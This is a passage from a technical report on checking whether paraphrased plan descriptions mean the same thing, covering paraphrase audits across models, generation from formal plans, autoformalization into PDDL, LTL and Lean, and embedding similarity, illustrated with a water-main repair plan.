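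*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave its human validators a list of changes that make a paraphrase wrong: a flipped negation, a relevant change of tense, a different number or name, a different modality ("must" for "may"), a reversed comparison, a swapped subject and object, and any other omission, weakening or addition. Validators who rejected a paraphrase could write a corrected one instead of dropping the item, which keeps difficult sentences in the set. For plans, the list also needs to name changes to the order of steps and the direction of each "if", because validators can easily skim past the catch-all at the end.

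How often paraphrases change the meaning depends heavily on the text. In *SPENCE* (2026), which rewords questions put to databases, people judged more than 85% of 300 paraphrases fully equivalent, compared with at least 92% in *Same Question, Different Answers*. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) paraphrases multi-step chains of reasoning, which are the most like plans of these texts. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrased chains per subject with their originals and accepted 98% in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic, though its judgments may contain errors.

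If a paraphrase changes the instructions and nobody notices, its effect can be mistaken for a property of the model under test. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, define an instruction-preserving paraphrase as one that keeps the same objective, output format, constraints and requirements. They wrote three such paraphrases of a prompt that asks a model to sort news items and answer in a strict format. Llama-3-8B gave fully valid answers 51.0% of the time under the original and 8.8% under one of the paraphrases, while its choice of category mostly stayed the same. The model may be that sensitive to wording, or the paraphrase may state the format less firmly. Someone has to compare the two prompts line by line to find out, because the model's answers are consistent with both explanations.

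### Flagging bad paraphrases by agreement across models

Thomas and Thomas (2026) propose a low-effort way to find faulty rewordings in *FormInv*. They took 103 theorems from Lean's Mathlib library and asked GPT-4o to reword each in up to eight ways, such as changing the notation, reversing a comparison, unpacking a definition or changing the connective ("exactly when" for "if and only if"). The prompt required each paraphrase to keep the exact logical content and truth value. Nine language models then judged whether each statement was true.

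Every original is a theorem, so every correct paraphrase is also true. If only one model accepts the theorem and rejects the paraphrase, that model has probably made a mistake, but if most models do so, the error is more likely in the paraphrase. The audit therefore flags a paraphrase when at least six of the nine models get the original right and the paraphrase wrong. It needs no separate judge of equivalence and costs under $10.

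The rewordings with changed connectives were the worst group. Two people reviewed 15 of them and found 7 wrong (47%), all of which the audit had flagged. Their agreement was moderate, and they settled their differences by discussion. With only 15 items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 70%. All seven wrong rewordings replaced the theorem's "if" with a two-way connective. The theorem says that if a number divides two others, it divides their sum. GPT-4o wrote that a number divides the sum of two numbers "exactly when it divides each", which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. The instruction to use a new connective probably caused this mistake.

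Thomas and Thomas flagged 11 paraphrases in all, and the others failed differently:

- One passive reversed a relation. The theorem concerns the numbers that zero divides, in the sense of having them as multiples, and the paraphrase speaks of a number that "is divided by zero".
- Another paraphrase dropped the setting. The square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number for real numbers, but not for complex ones: for the imaginary unit *i*, the first is 1 and the second is −1. The original was about ordered number systems, and the paraphrase said only "a number".

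Removing the seven bad connective paraphrases cut the models' failure rate on that group from 22.2% to about 11%. About half of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the models correctly rejecting false statements.

Removing the flagged paraphrases did not eliminate the models' sensitivity to wording. Thomas and Thomas took the 43 theorems, from a subset of 50, that every model got right in the original wording, and counted how often at least one unflagged paraphrase flipped a model's answer. This happened for 4.7% of the theorems with DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated sampling showed that nearly all of Haiku's flips were stable. Some could still come from faulty paraphrases, because if only five of the nine models label a false paraphrase as false, it stays in the set and those five count as inconsistent even though they answered correctly.

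#### The effect on a published ranking

Thomas and Thomas then audited MathCheck, an existing benchmark of mathematical word problems in which GPT-4-Turbo had written the paraphrases. With four models, the rule was that all four solve the original and at least three fail the paraphrase. It flagged 4 of the 129 groups, or 3.1%. Dropping them changed the order of the models:

| Model | Consistently correct, all 129 groups | Consistently correct, without the 4 flagged |
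|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

GPT-4o fell in the ranking because it had given the expected answer to three of the four flagged paraphrases, while the other models had failed all four. In the full set, each model was one group ahead of the next, so four bad items were more than enough to reorder them. The reordering reflects how close the models were as much as the size of the errors.

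It's also unclear whether all four paraphrases are wrong. One changed "0.5 hours" a day to "30 minutes" a day, which is the same length of time, but all four models multiplied by 30 and got 2,100 instead of 35. The rewording is faulty only if it also lost the units of some other quantity, which is how Thomas and Thomas classify it; otherwise the models made a mistake. A flag shows only that most models didn't give the expected answer, and a person still has to find out why. When one model gives the expected answer and three don't, deleting the item removes an error if the text is wrong, but penalises the model that got it right if the text is merely hard.

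The audit also misses errors. Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the groups themselves and found four bad paraphrases, none of which the audit had flagged. In one, "four times as old as" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models took it to mean four times, as most people would, and gave the expected answer. If the four flagged groups are all faulty too, the total is at least 8 of 129, twice the headline figure. In a separate trial with ten planted pairs, the audit caught all eight errors that reversed a statement's truth value. It missed a wrong paraphrase of a false statement, because the paraphrase was also false and the models' answers matched the label.

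This audit needs care when applied to plans, because a plan isn't true or false. Suppose nine approvers pass the original repair plan and seven of them refuse the rewording. The rewording may have changed the plan, or all seven may be responding to its tone, which is the effect an invariance test looks for. A tester who discards pairs because the verdicts differ will lose the best findings. It would be safer to ask the models factual questions about each text separately, such as "May the crew shut the valve before the notices go out?", and flag the pair if most of the answers change.

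### Eight transformations from one study

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) combines rules and model-written paraphrases. The study applied eight transformations to 19 science and mathematics problems and compared the answers of seven language models. It counts a transformation as preserving meaning if every correct solution to one version is also correct for the other. This test is reasonable for a physics problem, but a plan can change considerably without changing its result, so the right-hand column applies the stricter standard for plans.

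| Transformation | What it does | Does it preserve a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | repeats the text | Yes; any change in the answer is ordinary noise |
| Paraphrase | changes words and syntax | Only if it avoids the errors described above |
| Reordered facts | shuffles independent facts | Yes for background facts, rarely for steps |
| Expansion | adds definitions and clarifications | Only if the additions settle nothing the original left open; "notify, for instance by text message" is borderline |
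| Contraction | cuts what seems inessential | Only if no cut phrase limits the plan, as "by evening" might |
| Academic framing | presents the text as an exercise | The steps survive, but the approver learns that nothing real is at stake |
| Business framing | presents the text as a workplace task | The steps survive, but the setting may suggest stakes or authority |
| Contrast | adds alternatives or common misconceptions | No |

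De Zarzà and colleagues describe the contrast as a control that isn't strictly meaning-preserving, although their abstract lists it among eight "semantic-preserving transformations". One of their main results is that it was the only transformation that lowered every model's score, by between 0.088 and 0.449 on a measure of similarity to the reference solution. This shows that added distractions hurt performance, but it isn't a failure of invariance.

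For the other transformations, the only check they name is "manual validation" of the generated texts, and they report neither an error rate nor how many texts were rejected. Each model answered each version only once, at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. We therefore can't tell from the paper's numbers whether DeepSeek-R1's score dropped by 0.171 after facts were reordered because of the new order, noise, or a "fact" that depended on the one next to it.

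### Writing both texts from one formal plan

The third method doesn't start from a text at all. The tester writes the plan once in a formal language, and a program produces both descriptions from it. Two formal statements, before(notify, shut) and if(pass, reopen, trucks), could yield either of these:

> Notify the households, then shut valve A. If the test passes, reopen the valve; otherwise send trucks.

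> Shut valve A, but notify the households first. Send trucks unless the test passes, in which case reopen the valve.

The texts are equivalent by construction as long as each writing rule expresses its formal statement correctly. The checker examines the rules once, and the result covers every pair of texts they produce, so nobody has to compare the texts themselves.

Simple templates are enough for this example. For richer language, the program needs a grammar, often that of a controlled natural language, which is a fragment of English with exact rules for which sentences are allowed and what they mean. *A Multilingual Semantic Wiki Based on Attempto Controlled English and Grammatical Framework* (2013) describes the basic method, in which software parses a sentence into a tree representing its structure, then writes the tree out as a new sentence, possibly in another language.

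*Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) presents the most developed recent example, Informath, which turns formal statements into ordinary mathematical prose. Informath first converts a formal statement into a plain, stiff sentence structure, then applies rewriting rules to produce variants, each of which must translate back to the same formal statement. For example, "For all numbers *n*, *n* is even or *n* is odd" becomes "every number is even or odd". One formal statement often yields thousands of variants, which the software ranks, penalizing length, nesting and ambiguity.

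Ranta found that translating back correctly isn't enough. The grammar allows "every number is not even" to mean either that no number is even or that not all of them are, and the readers he asked disagreed about which it meant. Informath therefore recognises the sentence in other people's texts but never writes it. It also avoids "A and B or C", preferring "either A and B or C" or "A and either B or C". A generator of plan descriptions should likewise leave out any sentence that some readers interpret differently, even if the grammar allows the intended reading.

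Trusting the rules instead of the texts has its own risks. If a phrase table renders before(notify, shut) as "notify the households and shut the valve", every text that uses the phrase loses the order. When both texts in a pair use it, they misstate the plan in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Informath lets users add their own variants, such as "B if A" for "if A then B", with one rule for writing the phrase and another for its meaning. The software doesn't derive the first rule from the second, so someone has to check that they match. Informath's definitions also use "if" in the sense of "if and only if", a convention that mathematicians will understand but a crew reading "the line counts as safe if the test passes" might not.

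The main drawback is that the texts can read unnaturally. Ranta quotes three standard objections to symbolic generation: the output is rigid, the tools are hard to build, and each formal language needs its own. He accepts these as a fair list of what a good system must overcome. Informath can express a lot with about 200 grammar rules on top of a shared library, but when it has no better phrase it falls back on wording like "it is not the case that" or "the set of proofs that *P*". A committee used to memos from colleagues may respond differently to such prose, so stable verdicts on it are only weak evidence that verdicts on memos would be stable. Ranta suggests having a language model choose the most natural variant, which suits a tester well because the model only chooses among correct sentences and so can't introduce an error.

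Construction can't certify a text that already exists, because its guarantee covers only sentences generated by the rules. Suppose an AI agent has submitted a plan in its own words, and the tester wants to know whether the wording swayed the approver. The tester would have to parse the agent's text with the grammar, which may fail or may return several readings, and choosing one requires a judgement about what the agent meant. Ranta points out that ordinary language has no formal definition, so no automatic procedure can confirm that a formal version matches the original. The tester can compare two generated texts instead, but that doesn't test the agent's own wording.

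### Safe rewordings test less

The rewordings that are easiest to certify are generally the least likely to change a verdict. Synonyms hardly changed the verdicts of Weng and colleagues' safety judges, while moved exceptions changed them much more, at least in two of the models. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger found a similar pattern in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, which compared human and machine paraphrases of the same 1,000 reasoning problems. People wrote 7,782 of the paraphrases and two language models wrote 7,295, and one of the three researchers checked them all.

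| Average over each of four datasets | Machine paraphrases | Human paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in wording from the original | 24 to 31 | 34 to 40 |
| Difference in sentence structure | 18 to 22 | 22 to 27 |
| Similarity in meaning, by an automatic score | 67 to 76 | 59 to 67 |

On three of the four datasets, the model under test was more consistent across the machine paraphrases. A separate program was 3 to 4% more likely to find that a machine paraphrase and its original implied each other. A tester who used only machine paraphrases would have had fewer doubtful pairs and a more favorable result.

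Part of that gap may exist because the instructions let human writers change the content. Srikanth and colleagues asked only that a paraphrase fit the situation and keep the right answer, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". That change is acceptable when the question is whether the man has a reason to smile, but in a plan it would add a figure and a method of payment.

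The trade-off doesn't always hold, either. In *SPENCE*, the share of paraphrases that people judged equivalent didn't vary systematically with how much the sentence structure differed from the original. That was a small check on short questions, after filtering, but it fits the errors described above. Reordering clauses does little harm by itself. Most changes in meaning come from altering a few small words, such as "only", "all", "and" and "must", which can happen even when the rest of the sentence stays the same.

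A tester should therefore report results by type of rewording, since one overall rate depends on the mix. On the smaller set of 50 theorems in Thomas and Thomas, reversing a comparison tripped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.7% of cases and GPT-4o in none, while unpacking a definition tripped Sonnet in 6% and GPT-4o in 10%. Whoever chooses the rewordings can choose the winner. (The comparison group is small, and on the full set of 103 theorems Sonnet's rate was 8.3%.)

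A rewording that differs greatly from the original causes the least trouble when the equivalence check doesn't depend on resemblance. The backwards version of the water-main plan describes the steps from last to first, yet its ordering constraints have the same transitive closure as the original's. A generator could look for such texts by ranking its variants by their distance from the original instead of by brevity, and each variant would be as safe as the rules used to produce it.

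## Translating a description into a formal plan

When a program writes two descriptions from one formal plan, the tester already has the formal version. But people and AI agents usually write their plans in ordinary prose, so a tester who wants an exact comparison has to translate both descriptions into a formal language and then have a program compare the results. The program can compare them without error, but the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, and most of this method's errors arise there.

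### What the translator has to decide

Someone who reads the water-main plan settles several questions without noticing them. Someone who translates it has to write the answers down.

| Decision | In the text | Where two translations can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | "the 600 households", "valve A", "the pipe" | One group that the crew either notifies or doesn't, or 600 separate households, three of which it may miss |
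| Initial facts | none | A PDDL problem file has to list "valve A is open"; otherwise the crew can't shut the valve and no plan exists |
| Order | "then", three times | The notices go out before the shut-off, or they arrive before it |
| Conditions | "if the test passes", "otherwise" | "Otherwise" covers an inconclusive result, or only a failed one |
| Defaults | no deadlines, nothing about extra steps | The crew reopens the valve within the hour, or whenever it likes |

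Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing runs of events, suits this plan better than a PDDL problem file, because it can express the order of steps and the response to a test result. It adds four operators to ordinary logic. G *p* means that *p* holds at every moment from now on, F *p* that it holds at some moment from now on, and X *p* that it holds at the next moment. *p* U *q* means that *q* holds at some moment and *p* holds at every moment before it. With one event per moment, "¬" for "not" and "other" for any result except a pass, a translation of the original might be:

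- ¬shut U notify: the crew notifies the households, and doesn't shut the valve before it has done so.
- ¬replace U shut, and ¬test U replace: the same for the next two steps.
- F test: the crew tests the water.
- G(pass → F reopen): after a pass, the crew reopens the valve at some point.
- G(other → (F trucks ∧ G ¬reopen)): after any other result, it sends trucks at some point and never reopens the valve.

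For the "and" version, the first constraint becomes ¬replace U notify, and everything else stays the same. A program can now search for a run that satisfies one set of formulas and violates the other. It would find the run "shut, notify, replace, test, pass, reopen", the same difference witness as before. If the program shows that no such run exists, the two sets of formulas are equivalent.

This doesn't show whether the formulas match the texts. F sets no deadline, so a crew that gets a pass and reopens the valve a year later complies with the translation, but not with what the water company meant. A translator who reads "and" as "and then" will also write the same formulas for both versions, and that single mistake in one translation will lead the comparison to certify a pair that isn't equivalent.

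### A file that works can describe the wrong task

Running a translation is the easiest way to test it, but a translation that runs can still be wrong. In 2024, Zuo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to turn descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL problem files without giving it any examples. They found that 96.1% of the files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% correctly matched the task in the text. Long problems and abstract descriptions, such as "make a tower of height 3" instead of a list of blocks, were the hardest.

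A small translation error can change the meaning of a description and still produce a file that runs. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a reversed inequality, where "<" replaces ">" and the solver still finds a solution. Similarly, if a translator turns "keep the pressure below 60 psi" into "above 60 psi", a planner will find a plan that keeps the pressure above 60 psi.

Rosa and colleagues built a stricter chain of checks in 2026. A language model receives a description and the domain file, writes the problem file, and passes through the following:

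1. A parser checks the syntax.
2. A second program checks that the file declares every object it mentions and uses the domain's predicates correctly.
3. A planner looks for a plan, and a separate validator checks any plan it finds.
4. A critic, which is another call to a language model, compares the file with the description.

If a check fails, the model gets the diagnosis and tries again, up to three attempts in total. None of the four checks needs a correct reference file, since a real user wouldn't have one. The team used references only afterwards, to see how many final files matched them. In the runs reported below, the model also saw one worked example from the same domain. Each cell gives the share of files that passed all four checks, followed by the share that matched the reference.

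| Tasks | How the team matched files | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, three domains | semantic check | 58.3% / 41.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 100% / 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, the same three domains | semantic check | 75.0% / 71.4% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | structural matching | 48.3% / 65.0% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 66.7% |
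| PDDL 2.1, with times or quantities | structural matching | 73.3% / 6.7% | 96.7% / 13.3% | 100% / 21.7% |

Structural matching can reject a correct file, so the last row of the table doesn't show that nine in ten accepted files were wrong. In the Planetarium runs without a worked example, the semantic check found every file from Opus 4.7 equivalent to its reference, but structural matching recognised only 76.7% of them. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 93.2% and 81.4%. The true share of correct files for the PDDL 2.1 tasks could therefore be far above the share that matched. Rosa and colleagues call the measure reconstruction of the reference, not preservation of meaning.

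Still, some of those files are wrong. In one task, a rover has to take a soil sample, and the description also includes the instruction to "minimize the recharge counter". GPT-4.1-mini's file contained the sample and the starting count but left out that instruction. The file parsed, a planner solved it, and the critic accepted it. The water company would have the same problem with "use as few truck trips as possible". A file without that clause has many valid plans, some with twice as many trips as necessary.

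#### The critic

Only the critic compares the file with the text, so the chain depends on it to catch a lost clause. The team read 24 of the GPT-4.1-mini outputs by hand and compared their own judgement with the critic's:

| | Faithful to the text | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the readers in 13 of the 24 cases, while a critic that accepted everything would have agreed in 17. The team chose the sample to cover different kinds of problem, so these rates don't apply to the whole run. In one wrong rejection, the critic treated a crate being "clear" as incompatible with the same crate resting on another one, but "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

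Bad criticism also led GPT-4.1-mini to change some files that had matched the reference so that they no longer did. In the three AutoPlanBench domains without a semantic check, the share of its files that matched fell during repair from 71.7% to 65.0% with a worked example, and from 66.7% to 56.7% without one.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have largely solved the simple tasks, at least in this format, which is a large change from 24.8%. But the format makes translation easier. The domain file supplies the vocabulary, and a program generated the AutoPlanBench descriptions from the reference files by template, so each sentence corresponds to a fact that the model has to write down. An engineer's memo doesn't match the formal facts so closely. A problem file also contains no steps, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can translate a sequence such as "notify, then shut".

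### An F1 of 96% on an easier question

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) does translate steps, and its headline figure is much higher. It uses language models to turn each plan into a Kripke structure and its goal into an LTL formula. A Kripke structure consists of a finite set of states, some of which are possible starting states, a relation specifying which states can follow which, and a label on each state listing the facts true in it. For the water main, one state might be labelled "valve open, households not notified", with a transition to another labelled "valve open, households notified".

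The translation has four parts:

1. Each fact about an object becomes a variable that is true or false.
2. The starting facts fix the initial values.
3. Each action becomes a rule that changes certain variables, provided its preconditions hold.
4. A variable named "stage" counts through the plan, so that the actions happen in the listed order.

The goal becomes F(goal), which means the goal holds at some point. A model checker, a program that searches a structure for runs that violate a formula, then decides whether the plan is valid.

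| Model and method | No usable output | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal translation | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-5, formal translation | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The score is hard to compare with the figures from Rosa and colleagues because the question is much easier. The tasks come from the PlanBench benchmark, where the question is why a plan fails, but Ramani and colleagues simplified this to whether it fails. A translation can omit a lot and still lead to the right yes/no answer. For example, if a plan has two fatal flaws and the translation drops one, the plan is still invalid. By contrast, a problem file matches its reference only if every object and fact is correct. About 58% of the plans seem to have been valid,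 so a program that called every plan valid would have scored an F1 of about 73%.

The 96.30% also leaves out the 6.87% of plans for which GPT-5's output didn't run. If those count as errors, accuracy falls from 95.89% to about 89%. GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans directly, without a formal model. Ramani and colleagues argue that a formal check offers guarantees that a direct judgement lacks. This is true of the model checker, but they also report that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan, and in those cases the guarantee is of little use.

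The "stage" variable would mislead a tester because it puts all the actions in a single sequence. A translator working on the "and" version of the repair has to order the notices and the shut-off, and will almost certainly use the order in which the text mentions them, which is also the order in the original. Both descriptions then yield the same Kripke structure, which hides the difference between them even though the translator read both correctly.

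### When a rewording changes the translation

A tester translates two wordings, so it matters whether a model's translation stays the same when only the wording changes. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reworded theorem statements with 60 fixed rules, such as changing "if … then" to "whenever", "abelian group" to "commutative group", or "Prove that" to "We show that". Four OpenAI models translated each original statement and its reworded version into Lean, and the team tested each pair of translations with BEq+, the proof-based equivalence check from Poiroux and colleagues.

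Only 11 to 24% of the translations compiled, depending on the model and the benchmark. Lean rejected the rest as malformed. In one typical failure, o1 translated "if |*G*| = 132 then *G* is not simple" correctly, but when the text used "implies" instead, it wrote SimpleGroup, a name that doesn't exist in the library, rather than IsSimpleGroup. Both translations compiled in 602 pairs, and BEq+ found all of them equivalent. Feng and colleagues conclude that rewording affects whether a translation compiles, not what it means.

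That would help a tester, because a translation that doesn't compile is much easier to notice than one that compiles with a different meaning. When a translation doesn't compile, the tester can try again or leave the pair undecided.

The paper's numbers don't quite agree. It counts a pair as inconsistent if either translation fails to compile, and reports that 19.1 to 49.5% of the pairs on one benchmark, ProofNet#, were consistent. But both translations compiled in only 6.8 to 14.3% of those pairs, so by that rule the rate couldn't exceed 14.3%. Two of the three example failures also look like pairs in which both translations compile and BEq+ finds no equivalence, which shouldn't exist if the count is 602 out of 602. Even if that count is right, so few pairs compile that the ones that do are probably the easy statements. Compilation failures clearly cause most of the inconsistencies, but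 it is less certain that changes of meaning cause none.

In one of those examples, the theorem is that for *n* > 1, the residue classes modulo *n* are not a group under multiplication. Given "Prove that", o3 wrote in Lean that no group structure exists on the set of residue classes; given "We show that", it wrote that some residue class has no multiplicative inverse. Feng and colleagues count the first version as correct, because it agrees with the benchmark's reference, and the second as a weaker claim. This looks backwards. The first version leaves out the usual multiplication and is false, since the residue classes form a group under addition. The second is true, since zero has no inverse, and it is enough to establish the theorem.

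In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2026) found that rewording can also help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated ProofNet statements into Lean, 37.5% of its first attempts compiled with the original text, compared with 45.3% for paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini and 47.2% for its own. When GPT-4o-mini translated, the paraphrases lowered the rate from 9.7% to 7.3% and 7.0%. Both models wrote their paraphrases from the formal statements, not the original text, so Claude's gain may have come from wording that was closer to what Lean needs. Moore and Shah checked the paraphrases only by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning), which would barely change if a paraphrase dropped the word "only". They also didn't separate errors of meaning from errors of syntax, so their results can't settle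 the question Feng and colleagues raise.

### One text, several correct formal plans

A text often has more than one correct translation. "Notify the households" can mean that the company sends the notices or that the households receive them, and a formal plan with either meaning is a fair translation. These plans are not equivalent, because a crew could comply with one and violate the other. In Planetarium, by contrast, several files are correct because they all state the same task, and the equivalence check classes them as equivalent.

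Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, criticise the usual remedy of having an expert correct the formalisation. It is slow (they cite a case in which the expert needed 59 rounds to fix one domain), and the expert may choose a reading that the user didn't intend. For example, someone who asks for help managing new books may want them put quickly on any free shelf, or may want them sorted.

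Huang and colleagues' system asks several instances of a language model, set to give varied answers, to formalise every action. The results can be combined freely, so ten versions of each of five actions give 100,000 candidate domains. To reduce that number, the system uses a sentence encoder, which turns each text into an embedding, to score how well each formal action fits its description. It drops the low scorers before a planner tries combinations of the rest. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder on near misses, the errors a tester most needs to catch, which they made by swapping, negating, removing or adding a condition in a correct action.

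The system ends by ranking the surviving plans, which helps someone who needs one plan to carry out. A tester should keep all the surviving readings, since the approver may not have the best-ranked one in mind. Suppose a rewording of the water-main plan begins, "Make sure the 600 households know, then shut valve A." That wording clearly requires the households to receive the message.

| Reading of "notify" in the original | Are the two descriptions equivalent? |
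|---|---|
| The households receive the notices before the shut-off | yes |
| The company sends the notices before the shut-off | no; the notices may still be in the post when the crew shuts the valve |

As with ambiguous numbers, both texts should state the intended reading, for instance "make sure each household has received a notice".

### The same mistake twice

Suppose a rewording of the water-main plan drops the deliveries:

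> If the test passes, reopen the valve; otherwise keep it shut.

A crew that sends no trucks after a failed test complies with this text but violates the original, so that run is a difference witness. Now suppose the translation of the original also leaves out the trucks. The two formal plans are then identical, so the program correctly finds no run that separates them and certifies the pair, even though the original description requires trucks.

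The omission can also do harm when both texts contain deliveries. Suppose one says "deliver water by truck to every household" and the other says "deliver water by truck to households that ask for it". If both translations leave out the truck deliveries, they also leave out this difference, and comparing the formal plans more carefully can't reveal it.

Language models do make this mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists it among the known failures of such translations: a model "may just plainly forget to formalize certain parts" of a sentence. The tester can also cause it by accident. The prompt that Rosa and colleagues use tells the model to use only predicates compatible with the domain file, which is sensible because any others would fail the next check. But if the tester's domain file covers valves, pipes and notices and has no predicate for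 trucks, every translation of every version will omit the deliveries, however good the model is.

A simple test can find such gaps in each text separately. It deletes a clause from the description, translates the description again, and checks whether the formal plan changes. If "and deliver water by truck" is deleted and the formulas stay the same, the original translation omitted that clause. The test needs only one extra translation per clause. It doesn't catch a clause that the model has translated wrongly, because deleting that clause will still change the formulas.

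### Translating several times

Another precaution is to translate each text several times and compare the results. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking meaning an open challenge and describes majority voting among candidate translations as one line of work on it. The clearest benefit it reports from voting is fewer syntax errors, especially in weaker models. *SymDiag* (2026) formalises each step of a chain of reasoning in two branches and flags the steps on which they disagree.

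Repeating a translation helps remove only the errors that vary from run to run. Suppose that on 5% of texts the model always omits the trucks, perhaps because of the vocabulary, and that on the other 95% each run has a 5% chance of omitting them. A single translation then omits the trucks 9.8% of the time. The chance that every translation omits them is 5.0% with three runs and still 5.0% with ten. After the second or third run, further agreement provides almost no new evidence. A different model, a different prompt and an independently written vocabulary are more useful than further runs, provided they don't lead to the same error.

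Disagreement between runs is often more informative than agreement. If four translations take "otherwise" to cover an inconclusive result and three do not, a majority vote picks the first reading and hides the ambiguity in the text.

#### Ordering the candidates by strength

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) offers an alternative to voting that depends on what the formal rule is for. A company that enforces the rule needs a formula strong enough to imply the text, or some violations will go undetected. A customer who relies on the rule needs a formula that the text implies, or she will expect something the text doesn't promise. Each can therefore accept a translation that errs in one direction.

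Their example is the policy "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model proposes four formalisations, and a solver works out which of them imply which:

| Candidate | Every request must have | Implies |
|---|---|---|
| TLS_JWT | certificates on both sides of the connection and a signed token for payments | TLS, CRED |
| TLS_IP | certificates on both sides and an approved network address | TLS, CRED |
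| TLS | certificates on both sides | CRED |
| CRED | valid credentials of any kind | none of the others |

To find a formula that is safe to enforce, the search starts with a strong candidate that implies the policy and tries to weaken it one step at a time. At each step, it asks a language model whether the systems newly admitted by the weaker formula would still satisfy the policy, given the context. Moving from TLS_JWT to TLS, for example, admits systems in which every request has certificates but some have no token. If the context includes a card-industry standard that requires proof of payment-specific authorisation, the answer should be no, and the search stays at TLS_JWT. A second search starts with the weak candidates and moves towards stronger ones to find what the policy guarantees. Acar and Goldweber call the gap between the two results the ambiguity residue, a formula that describes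 the situations the candidates leave unsettled. The tester can use the residue to decide what to ask the person who wrote the policy, whereas a confidence score of 0.7 would only indicate that there may be a problem.

If the model wrongly answers no, the search stops early with a formula that is stricter than necessary but still safe. Only a wrong yes lets a violation through. An expert review of 20 security policies gave these results:

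| Method | Unsafe formula chosen |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among equivalent candidates | 25% |
| A language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10% |
| The same model judges each candidate separately, without the ordering | 25%, and it rejected every candidate in another 30% |
| Search through the ordered candidates | 0% |

Zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. On 152 further policies, the researchers inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged and confirmed that three were unsafe, so the method does sometimes fail. The majority vote's result is still a useful warning, because the most common translation was too weak to enforce in a quarter of the cases.

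Acar and Goldweber's method extends to pairs of texts, although they don't compare two texts themselves. If text A implies a formula, that formula implies a second one, and the second implies text B, then A implies B. Certifying equivalence also requires a similar chain from B back to A. The two chains form a loop, so everything on it must be equivalent, and neither text can have any ambiguity left. Therefore, one-sided safety, which makes the method practical for security policies, isn't enough for a tester. She can use the residue to find out what to clarify before trying to certify the pair.

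*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) works on similar material with a chain more like the one from Rosa and colleagues. It translates policy documents into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. One set of checks covers syntax, vocabulary and contradictions, and a language model judges whether the result fits the policy. Leaving a rule out of the translation causes no syntax error or contradiction, so again only the language model could catch the omission.

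The checks in this section catch different errors:

| Error in translating the water-main plan | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| An undeclared object or a misspelt predicate | the parser or the vocabulary check |
| "Valve A is open" is missing from the starting facts | the planner, which finds no plan |
| One run out of five forgets the trucks | comparing the runs |
| Runs differ on whether "otherwise" covers an inconclusive result | comparing the runs, if the tester looks at the minority |
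| Every run forgets the trucks | deleting the clause and translating again |
| Every run reads "and" as "and then" | a reader who compares the formal plan with the text |

A reader can do the last check without knowing any logic if a program turns the formal plan into concrete runs. If the program shows her the sequence "shut, notify, replace, test" and reports that the formal plan forbids it, she only has to decide whether the text forbids it too. The "and" version doesn't, so she has found a mistake in the translation.

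## Asking language models whether two descriptions mean the same

Most current tests of rewordings have a program compare the two descriptions directly, instead of checking a description against a formal plan. The program may measure how similar the texts are, predict whether each follows from the other, or ask a language model whether they mean the same. All three methods are quick and work on any text, but none proves whether the descriptions are equivalent.

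### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and these numbers can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows *u* and *v*, or (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|). It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tester chooses a cutoff and accepts every pair that scores above it.

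The crudest embedding just counts how often each word occurs, so its scores are easy to work out by hand. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the water-main rewordings score as follows:

| Rewording | Same plan as the original? | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered version | yes | 0.93 |
| "And" version | no | 0.99 |
| "Only if" version | no | 0.99 |

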